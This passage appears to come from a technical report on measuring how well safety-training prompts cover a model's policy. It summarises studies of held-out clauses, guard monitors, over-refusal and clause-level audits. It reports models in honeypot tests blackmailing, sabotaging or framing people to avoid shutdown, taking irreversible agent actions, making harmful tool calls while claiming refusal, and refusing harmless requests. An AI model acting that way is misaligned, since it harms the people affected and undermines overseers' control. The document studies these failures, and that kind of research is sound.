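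Information about the missing clause can still leak into training. Prompts labelled with one clause may also test another, which is why Orgad and colleagues removed the overlapping malware prompts. In context distillation, the teacher's responses may mention the missing clause if the policy still contains it. A developer can leave the clause in the policy to learn what happens when a clause has no prompts, or remove it along with the prompts to test whether the model can extend its training to an unfamiliar topic.

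Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that existing safety classifiers have already been trained on huge collections of unsafe examples, so it is hard to find a kind of failure that is new to them. They therefore trained their own classifiers from pretrained models on a dataset that left out certain kinds of failure. They then had a judge model search samples of the training data for those kinds. It usually flagged less than 1 percent of the conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. The ordinary text used to pretrain the models may still have covered the same subjects.

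Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe another precaution in *ADAGUARD*. Their classifier receives a user's message and a list of written policies, and decides whether the message violates each one. They used a language model to turn category labels from public safety datasets into thousands of policy descriptions, but reserved 20 categories for testing before generating any. Splitting the data afterwards could have put different wordings of the same policy in both the training and test data. For their training and validation sets, they had tried to separate policies within a category by cosine similarity, but the policies were too similar for this to work.

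Reserving categories early didn't keep related topics out of training. The researchers grouped 130 harmful categories into 20 clusters based on embeddings of their names, then reserved one category from each cluster. The other categories in a cluster, often closely related to the reserved one, could stay in the training data. Clustering by name also separated some closely related topics, since three of the 20 reserved categories concerned malware or cyberattacks. Reserving whole clusters, after checking other clusters for related categories, would be a stricter test.

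The final test set was even less strict. Its messages came from other datasets whose categories often didn't match the reserved ones, so the researchers wrote additional policies for those categories. A language model then grouped all the test policies into 15 broad categories, including hate speech, privacy violations and malware. None of the 15 has exactly the same name as a training category, but the subjects clearly overlap. The test therefore measures performance on unfamiliar policy wording more than on unfamiliar topics.

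On this test set, training raised the F1 score of the larger of two classifiers from 74.8 to 80.1. F1 combines precision and recall. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compare this result with earlier stages of training and with other models, but not with a version trained on the reserved categories, so T can't be calculated. The classifier also receives the relevant policy as part of its input. An assistant working without the document could do much worse on a clause missing from its training prompts.

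### Removing kinds of failure and kinds of task

Feng and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without particular kinds of failure. Their guard models, which label conversations as safe or unsafe, learned from labelled examples and were not given a written policy. The basic version, built on Gemma 2 9B, detected 91 percent of unsafe conversations similar to its training data. On seven withheld kinds of failure, such as extreme sycophancy and deception about the use of software tools, it detected only 39 percent on average. Both results used a threshold at which the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe conversations similar to its training data.

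They then tested whether more varied training data would help. Adding one of the seven kinds to the training data sometimes improved detection of another, but some kinds were very similar. For example, training on one form of deception about tools helped detect the other. A model trained on six kinds might therefore do well on the seventh simply because one of the six resembled it.

To separate the two effects, the researchers tried two approaches for each kind of failure. In the first, they trained a separate guard model on each of the other six kinds, alongside the basic data, and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six models flagged it. In the second, they trained a single model on the basic data and all six kinds together. Both approaches can benefit if one of the six kinds resembles the one being tested, but only the single model learns from all six at once. If it detects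 clearly more conversations than the six separate models do, the variety itself has probably helped.

The single model did much better than the six separate models on hidden tool use and scheming, and about the same on most of the other kinds. The comparison slightly favours the separate models, because each can wrongly flag 1 percent of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6 percent. Variety may therefore help a little more than the results suggest, but Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone to prevent unfamiliar failures. Similarly, adding clauses to a prompt set may improve the model's behaviour on some of the clauses still missing and do little for others.

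A removal test in *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) gave similarly uneven results. HyperSafe is meant for models that have become less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. It adds a small network that scores each prompt and triggers a refusal for harmful ones. A second network generates this small one from the fine-tuned model's internal activations. The second network is trained on examples from models fine-tuned on 18 datasets, including mathematics, question answering and general instruction-following.

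Aliev and colleagues left out groups of these datasets and tested the system on unseen fine-tuned models. Leaving out the instruction-following group substantially raised the harmful rate on all the test models, while leaving out any other group had very little effect. In a separate test, the system still worked with up to four datasets removed but became much worse when more were removed. The small networks had trained on a balanced mix of harm categories, so these tests removed ordinary tasks rather than harm topics, and they involved no written policy. The researchers could identify the important group only by removing each one in turn, because a count of missing groups would not have distinguished between them.

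## Training experiments on unfamiliar settings, request forms and near-boundary prompts

A prompt set can include every topic in a policy and still leave gaps. Its prompts may all come from ordinary chat, although the model will also use software tools. They may ask only for written answers, or call only for refusals. Researchers have varied each of these features while keeping the topics roughly the same, and one group also varied the responses.

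### Better responses to the same prompts

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its models in 2025. When working as autonomous agents in a fictional organisation, the models sometimes acted unethically to pursue their goal or prevent their own shutdown. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, another to sabotage research and a third to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases, averaged over the three tests.

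The researchers first trained the model on scenarios that closely resembled the honeypot tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. A nearest-neighbour measure that used the honeypots as its reference set would probably have scored this training set highly, but training on it lowered the rate of misaligned actions only to 15 percent.

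They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so this was context distillation with a few sentences in place of a policy. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the unethical option. After training on these transcripts, the rate was about 3 percent, and it fell to about 1 percent with almost three times as much text.

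Another dataset reached the same level with prompts much less like the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. For example, someone responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. A model drafts and rewrites each prompt, generates a response with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, then rewrites the response with the relevant section in view. Without the prompt rewriting, the rate was 2 percent, within the margin of error. Without the response rewriting, it was 19 percent.

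| Training prompts | Responses | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, about 30 million tokens | Resist the temptation | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, about 30 million tokens | Generated with an extra instruction | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests, about 85 million tokens | Generated with an extra instruction | about 1% |
| Requests for advice | Not rewritten | 19% |
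| Requests for advice, 3 million tokens | Rewritten | about 1% |

Differences in the responses changed the results by 12 percentage points for the scenarios and 18 for the advice requests. A coverage measure based only on prompts would give nearly the same score to the sets that produced 15 and 3 percent. The filtering could have kept slightly different scenarios in each set, but the researchers repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results.

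Closeness to the tests didn't determine the result either, since the advice requests worked as well as the scenarios, which were closer to the tests and contained 28 times as much text. This is stronger evidence against distance measures than against clause coverage. To generate the advice requests, the researchers gave the model a summary of the failure (a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests) and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The model then wrote several types of prompt for each principle, so the advice set would have scored highly on a count of prompts for those principles. The researchers didn't test a version that omitted the relevant principles, so the experiment can't show whether covering them was necessary.

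The model trained on the advice set also did better outside the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either size of the scenario set. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

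### From chat to tools

Almost all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 used chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that when safety training doesn't cover a situation well enough, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In a honeypot, it would treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act as AI characters often do in science fiction.

Some of their results fit this explanation. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before the usual chat training. The model misbehaved less in the honeypots, even though the stories didn't target them. A larger collection of stories and documents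 about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Because these texts aren't prompts, no measure of prompt coverage would reflect the improvement.

The researchers also considered whether other parts of training had taught the bad behaviour. They think this less likely because alignment improved during reinforcement learning even in the baseline run. The evidence for the fallback hypothesis is indirect, because none of these experiments both measured and varied coverage.

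The researchers tested the effect of the setting more directly by changing the chat prompts used in reinforcement learning. They kept the users' harmful requests the same but added definitions of tools that the model never needed and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The model then improved faster on the honeypots. The post's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" misalignment, while its results section calls the gain small but significant. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

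This change would not affect clause counts or distances between the user messages, but it would show up in a table that crosses clauses with settings, as in coverage-driven verification. If the pharmacy's assistant will be able to look up customer records, an easy test would be for the developers to add the lookup tool's definition to some of the existing prompts, even where the right response doesn't use it.

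Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and developers with different models and training systems may get different results.

Other evidence on tools is mixed. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data, and measured how often they made harmful tool calls on behaviours absent from training. Three combinations of model and training recipe showed some transfer while preserving the tested harmless behaviour, but the same recipe didn't achieve both in every model. Each result comes from a single run. In the same paper, 33.6 percent of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. The pharmacy's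 assistant could similarly open a neighbour's record while telling the customer that it can't.

Tests without new training show the same mismatch. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that, across 2,304 prompts, a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) finds that models that refuse in chat don't always refuse when they control a robot, although it tested only one wording per task.

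Even training on tool use may not make safe behaviour carry over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained some models to imitate a safe teacher and others to imitate an unsafe one. In experiments with quadcopter navigation and with a language-model agent for managing customer relations, the models learned the training tasks about equally well from either teacher, but imitating the safe one was considerably harder on new tasks. A low error rate on the training tasks was therefore weak evidence that the safe behaviour would carry over.

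*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) found much better transfer with ReDiR, a method that takes the conversation and earlier actions into account when generating each action. ReDiR was trained only on file-system tools, then tested against attacks in eight other tool environments. Overall, attacks on the unmodified agents succeeded in 41 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the model. With ReDiR, they succeeded in no more than 13.3 percent of cases in any environment. This shows that developers don't always need training examples for every tool, but not that safety would also transfer from chat to tool use, since training and testing both involved tools.

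### Questions and requests to point

The form of the requested output can matter as much as the setting. Some vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can mark a place in an image by returning the coordinates of a point or box. This is called grounding, and a robot or another program can act on the coordinates directly. For *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether they ask for an answer in words or a location. In one pair, the user asks which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone. The model refused to name the object but drew a box around one. Averaged across five models, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for requests that asked for a location, depending on the subject.

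To test whether training on grounding requests helps with questions, and vice versa, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different parts of the same data. The full set had 120 refusals (100 for grounding requests and 20 for questions), 1,400 harmless requests on related subjects, and 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks. The refusals concerned direct harm and social stereotypes. A third test subject, robot safety, never appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version refused.

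| Safety data | Grounding: harm | Grounding: stereotypes | Grounding: robots | Questions: harm | Questions: stereotypes | Questions: robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 45.7 |
| Full set | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 79.9 |
| Questions only | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 63.4 |
| Grounding only | 94.2 | 91.7 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 84.8 |
| Direct harm only | 93.5 | 73.4 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
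| Stereotypes only | 78.5 | 90.7 | 25.6 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 53.0 |

These figures give T, the share of the improvement that remains when the developers leave out the relevant prompts. Without the stereotype data, the model still gained 75 percent of the improvement in refusing grounding requests about stereotypes. Without the direct-harm data, it gained 79 percent of the improvement on direct harm. Without any safety data in grounding form, T was below zero for both subjects because the model refused less often than before training. In this experiment, leaving out the request form reduced the improvement far more than leaving out a topic.

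However, the sets differed in more than the form of request. The question-only set had 20 refusals, none of them about stereotypes, while the grounding-only set had 100 across both subjects. Shayegani and colleagues argue that the small number can't fully explain the failure on grounding, because 20 refusals were enough to improve the model's answers to harmful questions. Every version in the table also kept the 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks, so the question-only set contained many grounding requests but no refusals of them. This may explain why the model ended up worse than it started. A fairer test would use the same number of refusals and the same subjects in each form.

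The grounding-only version also refused 55.0 percent of the harmless but risky-looking requests in MOSSBench, compared with 24.7 percent for the version trained on the full set and 15.3 percent for the model before training. The grounding-only safety data contained no harmless questions, so some of that version's high refusal rate on harmful questions may reflect a general tendency to refuse questions.

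A model can also do worse on an unfamiliar topic after training on more topics. The version trained only on direct harm refused 82.9 percent of the robot-safety grounding requests, while the version trained on the full set refused 68.9 percent. There were only 164 requests and one training run per version, so the difference could partly be chance. Ranking the two training sets by number of topics would have put the full set first.

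### Languages, encodings and length

Changing the language or encoding of a request had much less effect. When Guan and colleagues left non-English and encoded prompts out of the safety data, their model handled 97 percent of encoded harmful requests correctly. It handled 95 percent after training on all the data and 65 percent without safety training. On attacks translated into other languages, the corresponding figures were 69, 68 and 44 percent, so T was about 100 percent in both tests.

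One likely reason is that the model could turn the request into something familiar. In OpenAI's cipher example, the model decodes the message in its chain of thought before applying the policy, and its final answer is still ordinary text. But a grounding request calls for a different kind of output, and a refusal in words doesn't fit its usual format.

Models can fail in this way even when they recognise the harm. Shayegani and colleagues also tested VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before giving coordinates. On grounding requests about stereotypes, its written reasoning supported refusal 64.5 percent of the time, yet it marked a target in more than 99 percent of cases. Developers who count request forms should therefore separate those that change only the wording from those that change what the model has to produce. If the budget is limited, the second kind seems more important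 to cover.

The multilingual result also shows that filling a gap doesn't always help. Adding languages made no measurable difference, and nearly a third of the translated attacks still worked after training on all the safety data.

Length may be an exception among changes of wording. *Safety for Whom?* compares a training set that deliberately includes short and long prompts with one that leaves length to the generator. Training on the first set gave higher refusal rates at every length. The advantage was largest for prompts of two to eight words and smaller above 15 words, where the second set had better coverage. The sets were generated by different methods, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, counting the second set's prompts by length would have shown where it was weakest.

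### Prompts that disappear before training

Developers can lose some coverage between collecting prompts and training on them. The policy in *Safety for Whom?* forbids political manipulation and targeted persuasion but permits factual questions about politics. To create the training data, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, checked the response with the WildGuard classifier, and removed the instruction before training. A simple version of this method would discard any prompt that the model answered despite the instruction.

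The first attempt failed on 8,009 of 40,293 prompts, or 19.88 percent. The researchers retried these prompts several times with increasingly strong instructions, which reduced the failures to 79, or 0.20 percent. Another repair method paired each failed prompt with a general refusal from elsewhere in the dataset.

The lost prompts may be the most useful, because they are the hardest for the model to refuse. They could also all belong to the same few clauses. If the pharmacy lost 20 of its 100 prompts, the losses could include all 15 for clauses 3 and 4, and clause coverage would then fall from 80 to 40 percent. Developers should therefore calculate coverage from the prompts that remain after filtering.

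Recovering the prompts didn't clearly produce a better model. *Safety for Whom?* compares models trained on the unrepaired data and on data from each repair method, but doesn't claim a final ranking. In one comparison, the training data included 5,000 harmless prompts with responses from another source to limit over-refusal. The model trained without repair refused 15.2 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the model trained with general refusals attached to the failed prompts refused 25.2 percent. When the responses to the 5,000 harmless prompts were replaced with the model's own checked responses, these figures fell to 5.2 and 4.4 percent. Repeating a training run with a different random seed could change the XSTest result by up to eight percentage points, so the differences between the repaired and unrepaired data give little reason to prefer either. Changing the source of the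 harmless responses affected refusals more than restoring the missing fifth of the harmful prompts.

The recovered prompts came from the same generator and covered the same topic as the others, which may be why they added little. The result could have been different if the discarded prompts had been the only ones for a clause.

### Refusals that spread too far

Training on the set completed by retries raised refusal of forbidden political requests from 9.47 percent in the untrained model to 84.75 percent. That increase is the effect of the whole training set, so it doesn't show how much the retries contributed. The same training also cut unsafe responses on three general collections of harmful requests from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, although all the training prompts were about politics.

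Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 percent. The model had become much more likely to refuse almost anything that looked sensitive. A developer who measured only violations would miss this and might conclude that training on one topic was enough to teach the model about all the others.

Later results suggest that most of the transfer to other topics came from this general tendency. The researchers trained two kinds of model for twelve passes through the data, with two runs of each. Models trained only on political refusals gave unsafe responses to 0.2 percent of the general harmful requests and refused 70 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Models that also trained on about 5,000 harmless prompts, with their own checked responses, refused only 3 percent of the XSTest prompts but gave unsafe responses to 20.6 percent of the harmful requests, not far below the untrained model's 26.3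 percent. They still refused 76 percent of political requests, much more than before training. The researchers had retried failed prompts for only one of the two kinds, but this seems unlikely to explain such large changes.

This makes transfer in other experiments harder to interpret, because when every probe is a request for forbidden information, refusals could come from either a learned principle or a general tendency to refuse.

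Shayegani and colleagues found the same problem when they removed all the harmless requests from their safety data. The model refused at least 99.8 percent of harmful grounding requests in every subject, but it also refused every harmless grounding request about people in the stereotype test.

### Boundary pairs as training data

Boundary pairs give the model examples of where refusals should stop. *Safety for Whom?* turns each harmful political prompt into two new ones about the same event or institution, one permitted and one forbidden. In one pair, the permitted prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the forbidden prompt asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious.

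The researchers added 4,986 of the permitted prompts to a training set of 32,405 political refusals. During training, they kept the model's responses to the permitted prompts close to those of the original model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then tested the trained model on 1,539 held-out pairs generated from prompts that an earlier version of their pipeline had produced.

| Training data | Permitted prompts refused | Forbidden prompts refused |
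|---|---|---|
| Political refusals only | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With permitted prompts near the boundary | 4.16% | 87.72% |

On the held-out pairs, the added data prevented about 443 wrongful refusals and caused about 64 missed refusals. Adding the data is worthwhile if a missed refusal is less than about seven times as bad as a wrongful one, assuming that permitted and forbidden requests are equally common. In most products, permitted requests are far more common, which strengthens the case for adding the data. A clause on self-harm or customer data might still justify weighting missed refusals much more heavily.

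The effect was much larger than the variation between random seeds and also appeared in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models in that comparison had already trained on 5,000 harmless prompts from a general collection. Adding about as many permitted prompts near the boundary reduced wrongful refusals from 53.0 to 4.6 percent in Qwen and from 82.0 to 28.7 percent in the second model. The general prompts were evidently not enough to teach either model where the boundary lay.

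A suitable coverage measure could also detect this kind of change. In Equilbey's inequality, q is the share of prompts whose nearest training prompt requires the opposite response. Adding permitted prompts next to forbidden ones should reduce q for the permitted half of the held-out pairs. It may increase q slightly for the forbidden half, which would match the small loss of correct refusals. The researchers didn't calculate q, but developers who have response labels could compare it with over-refusal in their own models.

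The evidence comes from one topic. WildGuard checked much of the training data and graded the political tests, so any systematic error in how it identifies refusals would affect both.

The benefit was also limited to prompts near the boundary used in training. In the two-model comparison, Qwen's over-refusal rate on XSTest was 13.2 percent both before and after training on the pairs, and the other model's rate rose slightly. Training on a different set, made up of 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words such as "attack" in a discussion of an election campaign, did reduce over-refusal on XSTest. The pharmacy would therefore probably need permitted prompts for each clause that could cause wrongful refusals. Training on questions about the maximum dose on a label may do little to prevent the model from refusing a customer who asks to see their own prescription record.

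## Testing finished models section by section

Developers can also test the finished model on each policy section with held-out probes, which are test prompts kept out of training. Because probes test the model rather than its training data, they can expose failures that clause counts, distances and other coverage figures all miss. The table shows invented results for the pharmacy's trained assistant, with 60 probes for each clause.

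| Clause | Training prompts | Violations in 60 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doses | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| 2. Forgery | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| 3. Side effects | 10 | 3 (5%) |
| 4. Users at risk | 5 | 12 (20%) |
| 5. Customer data | 0 | 2 (3%) |

Developers who relied on the prompt counts would write new prompts about customer data first, but the probe results suggest that doses and users at risk need more attention. The assistant could do badly on clause 1 despite its 60 prompts if they were all rewordings of one question, or if the responses paired with them were poor. It could do well on clause 5 by generalising from other refusals.

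### Designing the probes

The developers first choose which clauses to test. If they use the same list as for the prompt counts, they can put a violation rate next to each count. Some clauses need more careful probes than others, because a generally well-behaved model would follow them without any special training. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's evaluation methods, says that the company briefs a model on 40 areas where its constitution is specific enough to differ from ordinary good behaviour, and that the model then writes scenarios that force a choice between the two. The pharmacy could get similar information by also running its probes on the model before safety training. If the model already passes a probe at that stage, passing it again later is little evidence of what the training taught.

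Like reference prompts, the probes should come from a different source than the training prompts, or the violation rate will probably look too low. The pharmacy could ask counter staff who haven't seen the training prompts to write down typical requests, or generate probes using a different model with different instructions. The developers can then measure the distance from each probe to its nearest training prompt and remove close copies. They should also include permitted requests near the policy's boundary to detect over-refusal.

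Each probe then needs a rubric, a short statement of what counts as a violation. If a parent asks whether a six-year-old can take the adult dose, the rubric for clause 1 might define a violation as recommending any dose above the label's maximum for that age. Refusals to state the child's dose should go in a separate over-refusal category.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks its rubrics. For each prompt, the researchers write hypothetical responses, and people label them as compliant or not. The researchers then test whether the rubric leads to the same verdicts. If it doesn't, they work out whether the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the human label is wrong.

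A model usually does the grading. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 Thinking receives the policy, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7 five times. The response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. The median limits the effect of an occasional odd score, but it can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. Even a small error rate matters when developers are looking for clauses with no violations. If a grader wrongly flags 2 percent of compliant responses, a model that always complies still has a 70 percent chance of at least one recorded violation in 60 probes. People should therefore read the flagged responses, and a sample of the others to look for missed violations.

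Finally, the developers report each section's violation rate and number of probes. An overall average is harder to interpret because it depends on how many probes each section has. Similarly, Guo and Wolfe caution against taking their own absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often real users raise each issue. They consider it more informative to compare models within one section.

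### Three audits of published policies

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals apply this procedure to the company's published policy. The set has 596 prompts for 225 clauses and covers every policy section that concerns text-only conversations. Each prompt is a short conversation. In one, the developer tells the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. A compliant response contains one haiku. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt.

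| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

In almost all top-level sections, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with a gap of at least 10 percentage points. In the section on doing the best work, the gap was almost 30 points. The top-scoring model was also the grader, which may have raised its score. With 596 prompts, the two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could be chance, but the 17-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-4o is too large to be.

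Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a "low-resolution view" of how well models follow the policy. The prompts are simple, everyday requests without tricks or attacks, and the set doesn't yet cover images or agents.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable clauses and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and tested seven models on each document. Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic, generated adversarial multi-turn scenarios. A second method searched for single prompts that would make a model violate a clause, to catch simpler failures that Petri misses. The researchers then checked the flagged transcripts against the policy.

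The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate on OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Checking flagged transcripts removes false alarms but can't find violations that nobody flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

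GPT-4o failed 28 percent of the simple prompts in OpenAI's audit but had a violation rate of only 11.7 percent in the other audit's adversarial scenarios. The two audits may have used different versions of the model and the policy, and they also count different things. OpenAI's grader fails any response that scores below 6 out of 7, including on style and quality, while the other audit counts transcripts with a confirmed breach. A violation rate from one audit therefore can't be used as a benchmark for another.

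*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models satisfy their developers' policies, using the developers' own models as judges. It audited 16 models from six developers against 118 statements (46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google), with 20 prompts per statement and 2,360 in total. When each company's model judged its own responses, Anthropic scored 81.6 percent, OpenAI 75.9 percent and Google 64 percent. Averaging over judges from all three companies changed the scores little. Google's statements come from Sparrow, a 2022 research system, so Google's newer models may never have been trained to follow them.

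These scores depend on how Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate prompts, answered them and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then selected prompts spread evenly over the ratings, so that the prompts for each statement would produce both good and bad responses. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the failure rates don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. This selection may also have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, because it was based on that model's own answers. All 16 models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

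### Where the failures remain

In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, the remaining violations cluster in three areas. Some models deny being an AI when a company has given them a persona and a user questions it. Some take irreversible actions when working as agents. Others invent figures and state them with unjustified precision.

Clause counts could easily miss the persona failures. Anthropic's constitution lets a company give its assistant a name and personality, but doesn't let the assistant deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A prompt set could contain many prompts about personas and many about honesty but none that combine them. If the pharmacy calls its assistant Anna, the developers need probes in which a customer asks whether Anna is a real pharmacist. Counting pairs of clauses, as in coverage-driven verification, would show whether the training set contains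 such conflicts.

The irreversible actions are consistent with evidence that safe behaviour in chat doesn't always carry over to tool use. However, auditors can't tell from the finished model whether the developers used too few training prompts with tools or the training failed for another reason. The invented figures are even harder to attribute to gaps in prompt coverage, because a model may not be able to detect when it lacks the relevant data.

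One of SpecEval's results suggests that models can follow many clauses without training prompts written for them. Overall, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's policy better than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic presumably didn't train them on it. Much of that policy probably describes behaviour that any developer would want. Anthropic's models did poorly on a more unusual requirement, that refusals should typically be one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. Claude's refusals were often longer and included comments that a reader could find judgemental. This is a reason for the pharmacy to prioritise clauses that differ from common practice when it writes training prompts, although the comparison involved only a few models and didn't vary the training data.

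### When the clause is at fault

A failed probe doesn't always mean that the model needs more training. Most models scored poorly on an OpenAI statement about preventing imminent harm, but Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the low scores came largely from models giving too much help. Under the statement, the assistant should try to prevent harm, but also acknowledge its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one case, the judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life.

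A developer who saw only the score might add training prompts for this clause. If the responses to those prompts followed the clause's literal wording, they would teach the model to withhold useful help in an emergency. Rewriting the clause is the better remedy. Someone should read at least a few failed responses for each weak clause before deciding whether to change the policy, the rubric or the training set.

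### How many probes a clause needs

The Model Spec Evals have about 2.6 prompts per clause, too few to show that a model follows any particular clause reliably. Suppose that the probes are a random sample of the relevant requests and that the model violates the clause on a share p of them. The chance of seeing no violations in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest violation rate that a clean result still allows at 95 percent confidence:

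p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three probes, this limit is 1 − 0.368, or about 63 percent, so a model could break a clause more than half the time and still pass all three. For a larger number of probes n, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Probes per clause | Highest rate allowed by zero violations | Probes needed for 225 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 675 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,250 |
| 20 | 14% | 4,500 |
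| 60 | 5% | 13,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 67,500 |

These limits apply to one clause at a time. If the developers want 95 percent confidence that none of the 225 clauses exceeds its limit, the limit after 60 clean probes rises from 5 to about 13 percent. One violation in 60 probes raises the limit for a single clause to 7.7 percent.

With so few probes, ranking the clauses is also unreliable. Suppose a model violates every clause 11 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking's overall rate. If each clause has two or three probes, about 60 of the 225 clauses would have at least one violation by chance, and about 165 would have none. A developer could spend weeks writing training prompts for those 60 clauses even though the model follows them as reliably as the rest.

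Small probe sets are better at finding clauses that the model violates often. If the model violates a clause half the time, three probes will reveal at least one violation 88 percent of the time. At a true rate of 10 percent, the chance is only 27 percent. To limit the total number of probes, developers can test every clause with a few, then write about 60 new ones for each clause that failed and for each clause where a violation would be serious. The second round needs new probes because some clauses may have failed the first partly by chance, and reusing those results would overstate how often the model violates them. The pharmacy's policy has only five clauses, so its developers can write 60 probes for each from the start.

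Pooling the probes for a section gives a more precise figure, but it can hide a clause that the model never follows. If a section has 80 probes and the model fails all three probes for one clause but passes the other 77, the section's violation rate is under 4 percent.

Extra probes help only if they add new requests. Sixty rewordings of one question about ibuprofen are closer to one probe than to sixty. Sampling 20 responses to each of three prompts shows how much the model's responses vary, but tests only three situations.

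### Scores in the latest system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic describes the model's adherence to the constitution as "particularly high". In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports better constitutional adherence than for Sonnet 4.6. Both statements concern overall adherence, so they don't identify the clauses on which adherence improved.

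A model can score better overall while doing worse on some subjects, as results for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, show. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios. But the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports setbacks in particular areas of the company's usage policy. Compared with Opus 5, it was slightly less likely to respond harmlessly to single harmful requests, mainly ones about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. These results don't measure constitutional adherence by section, because the usage policy and the constitution are separate documents.

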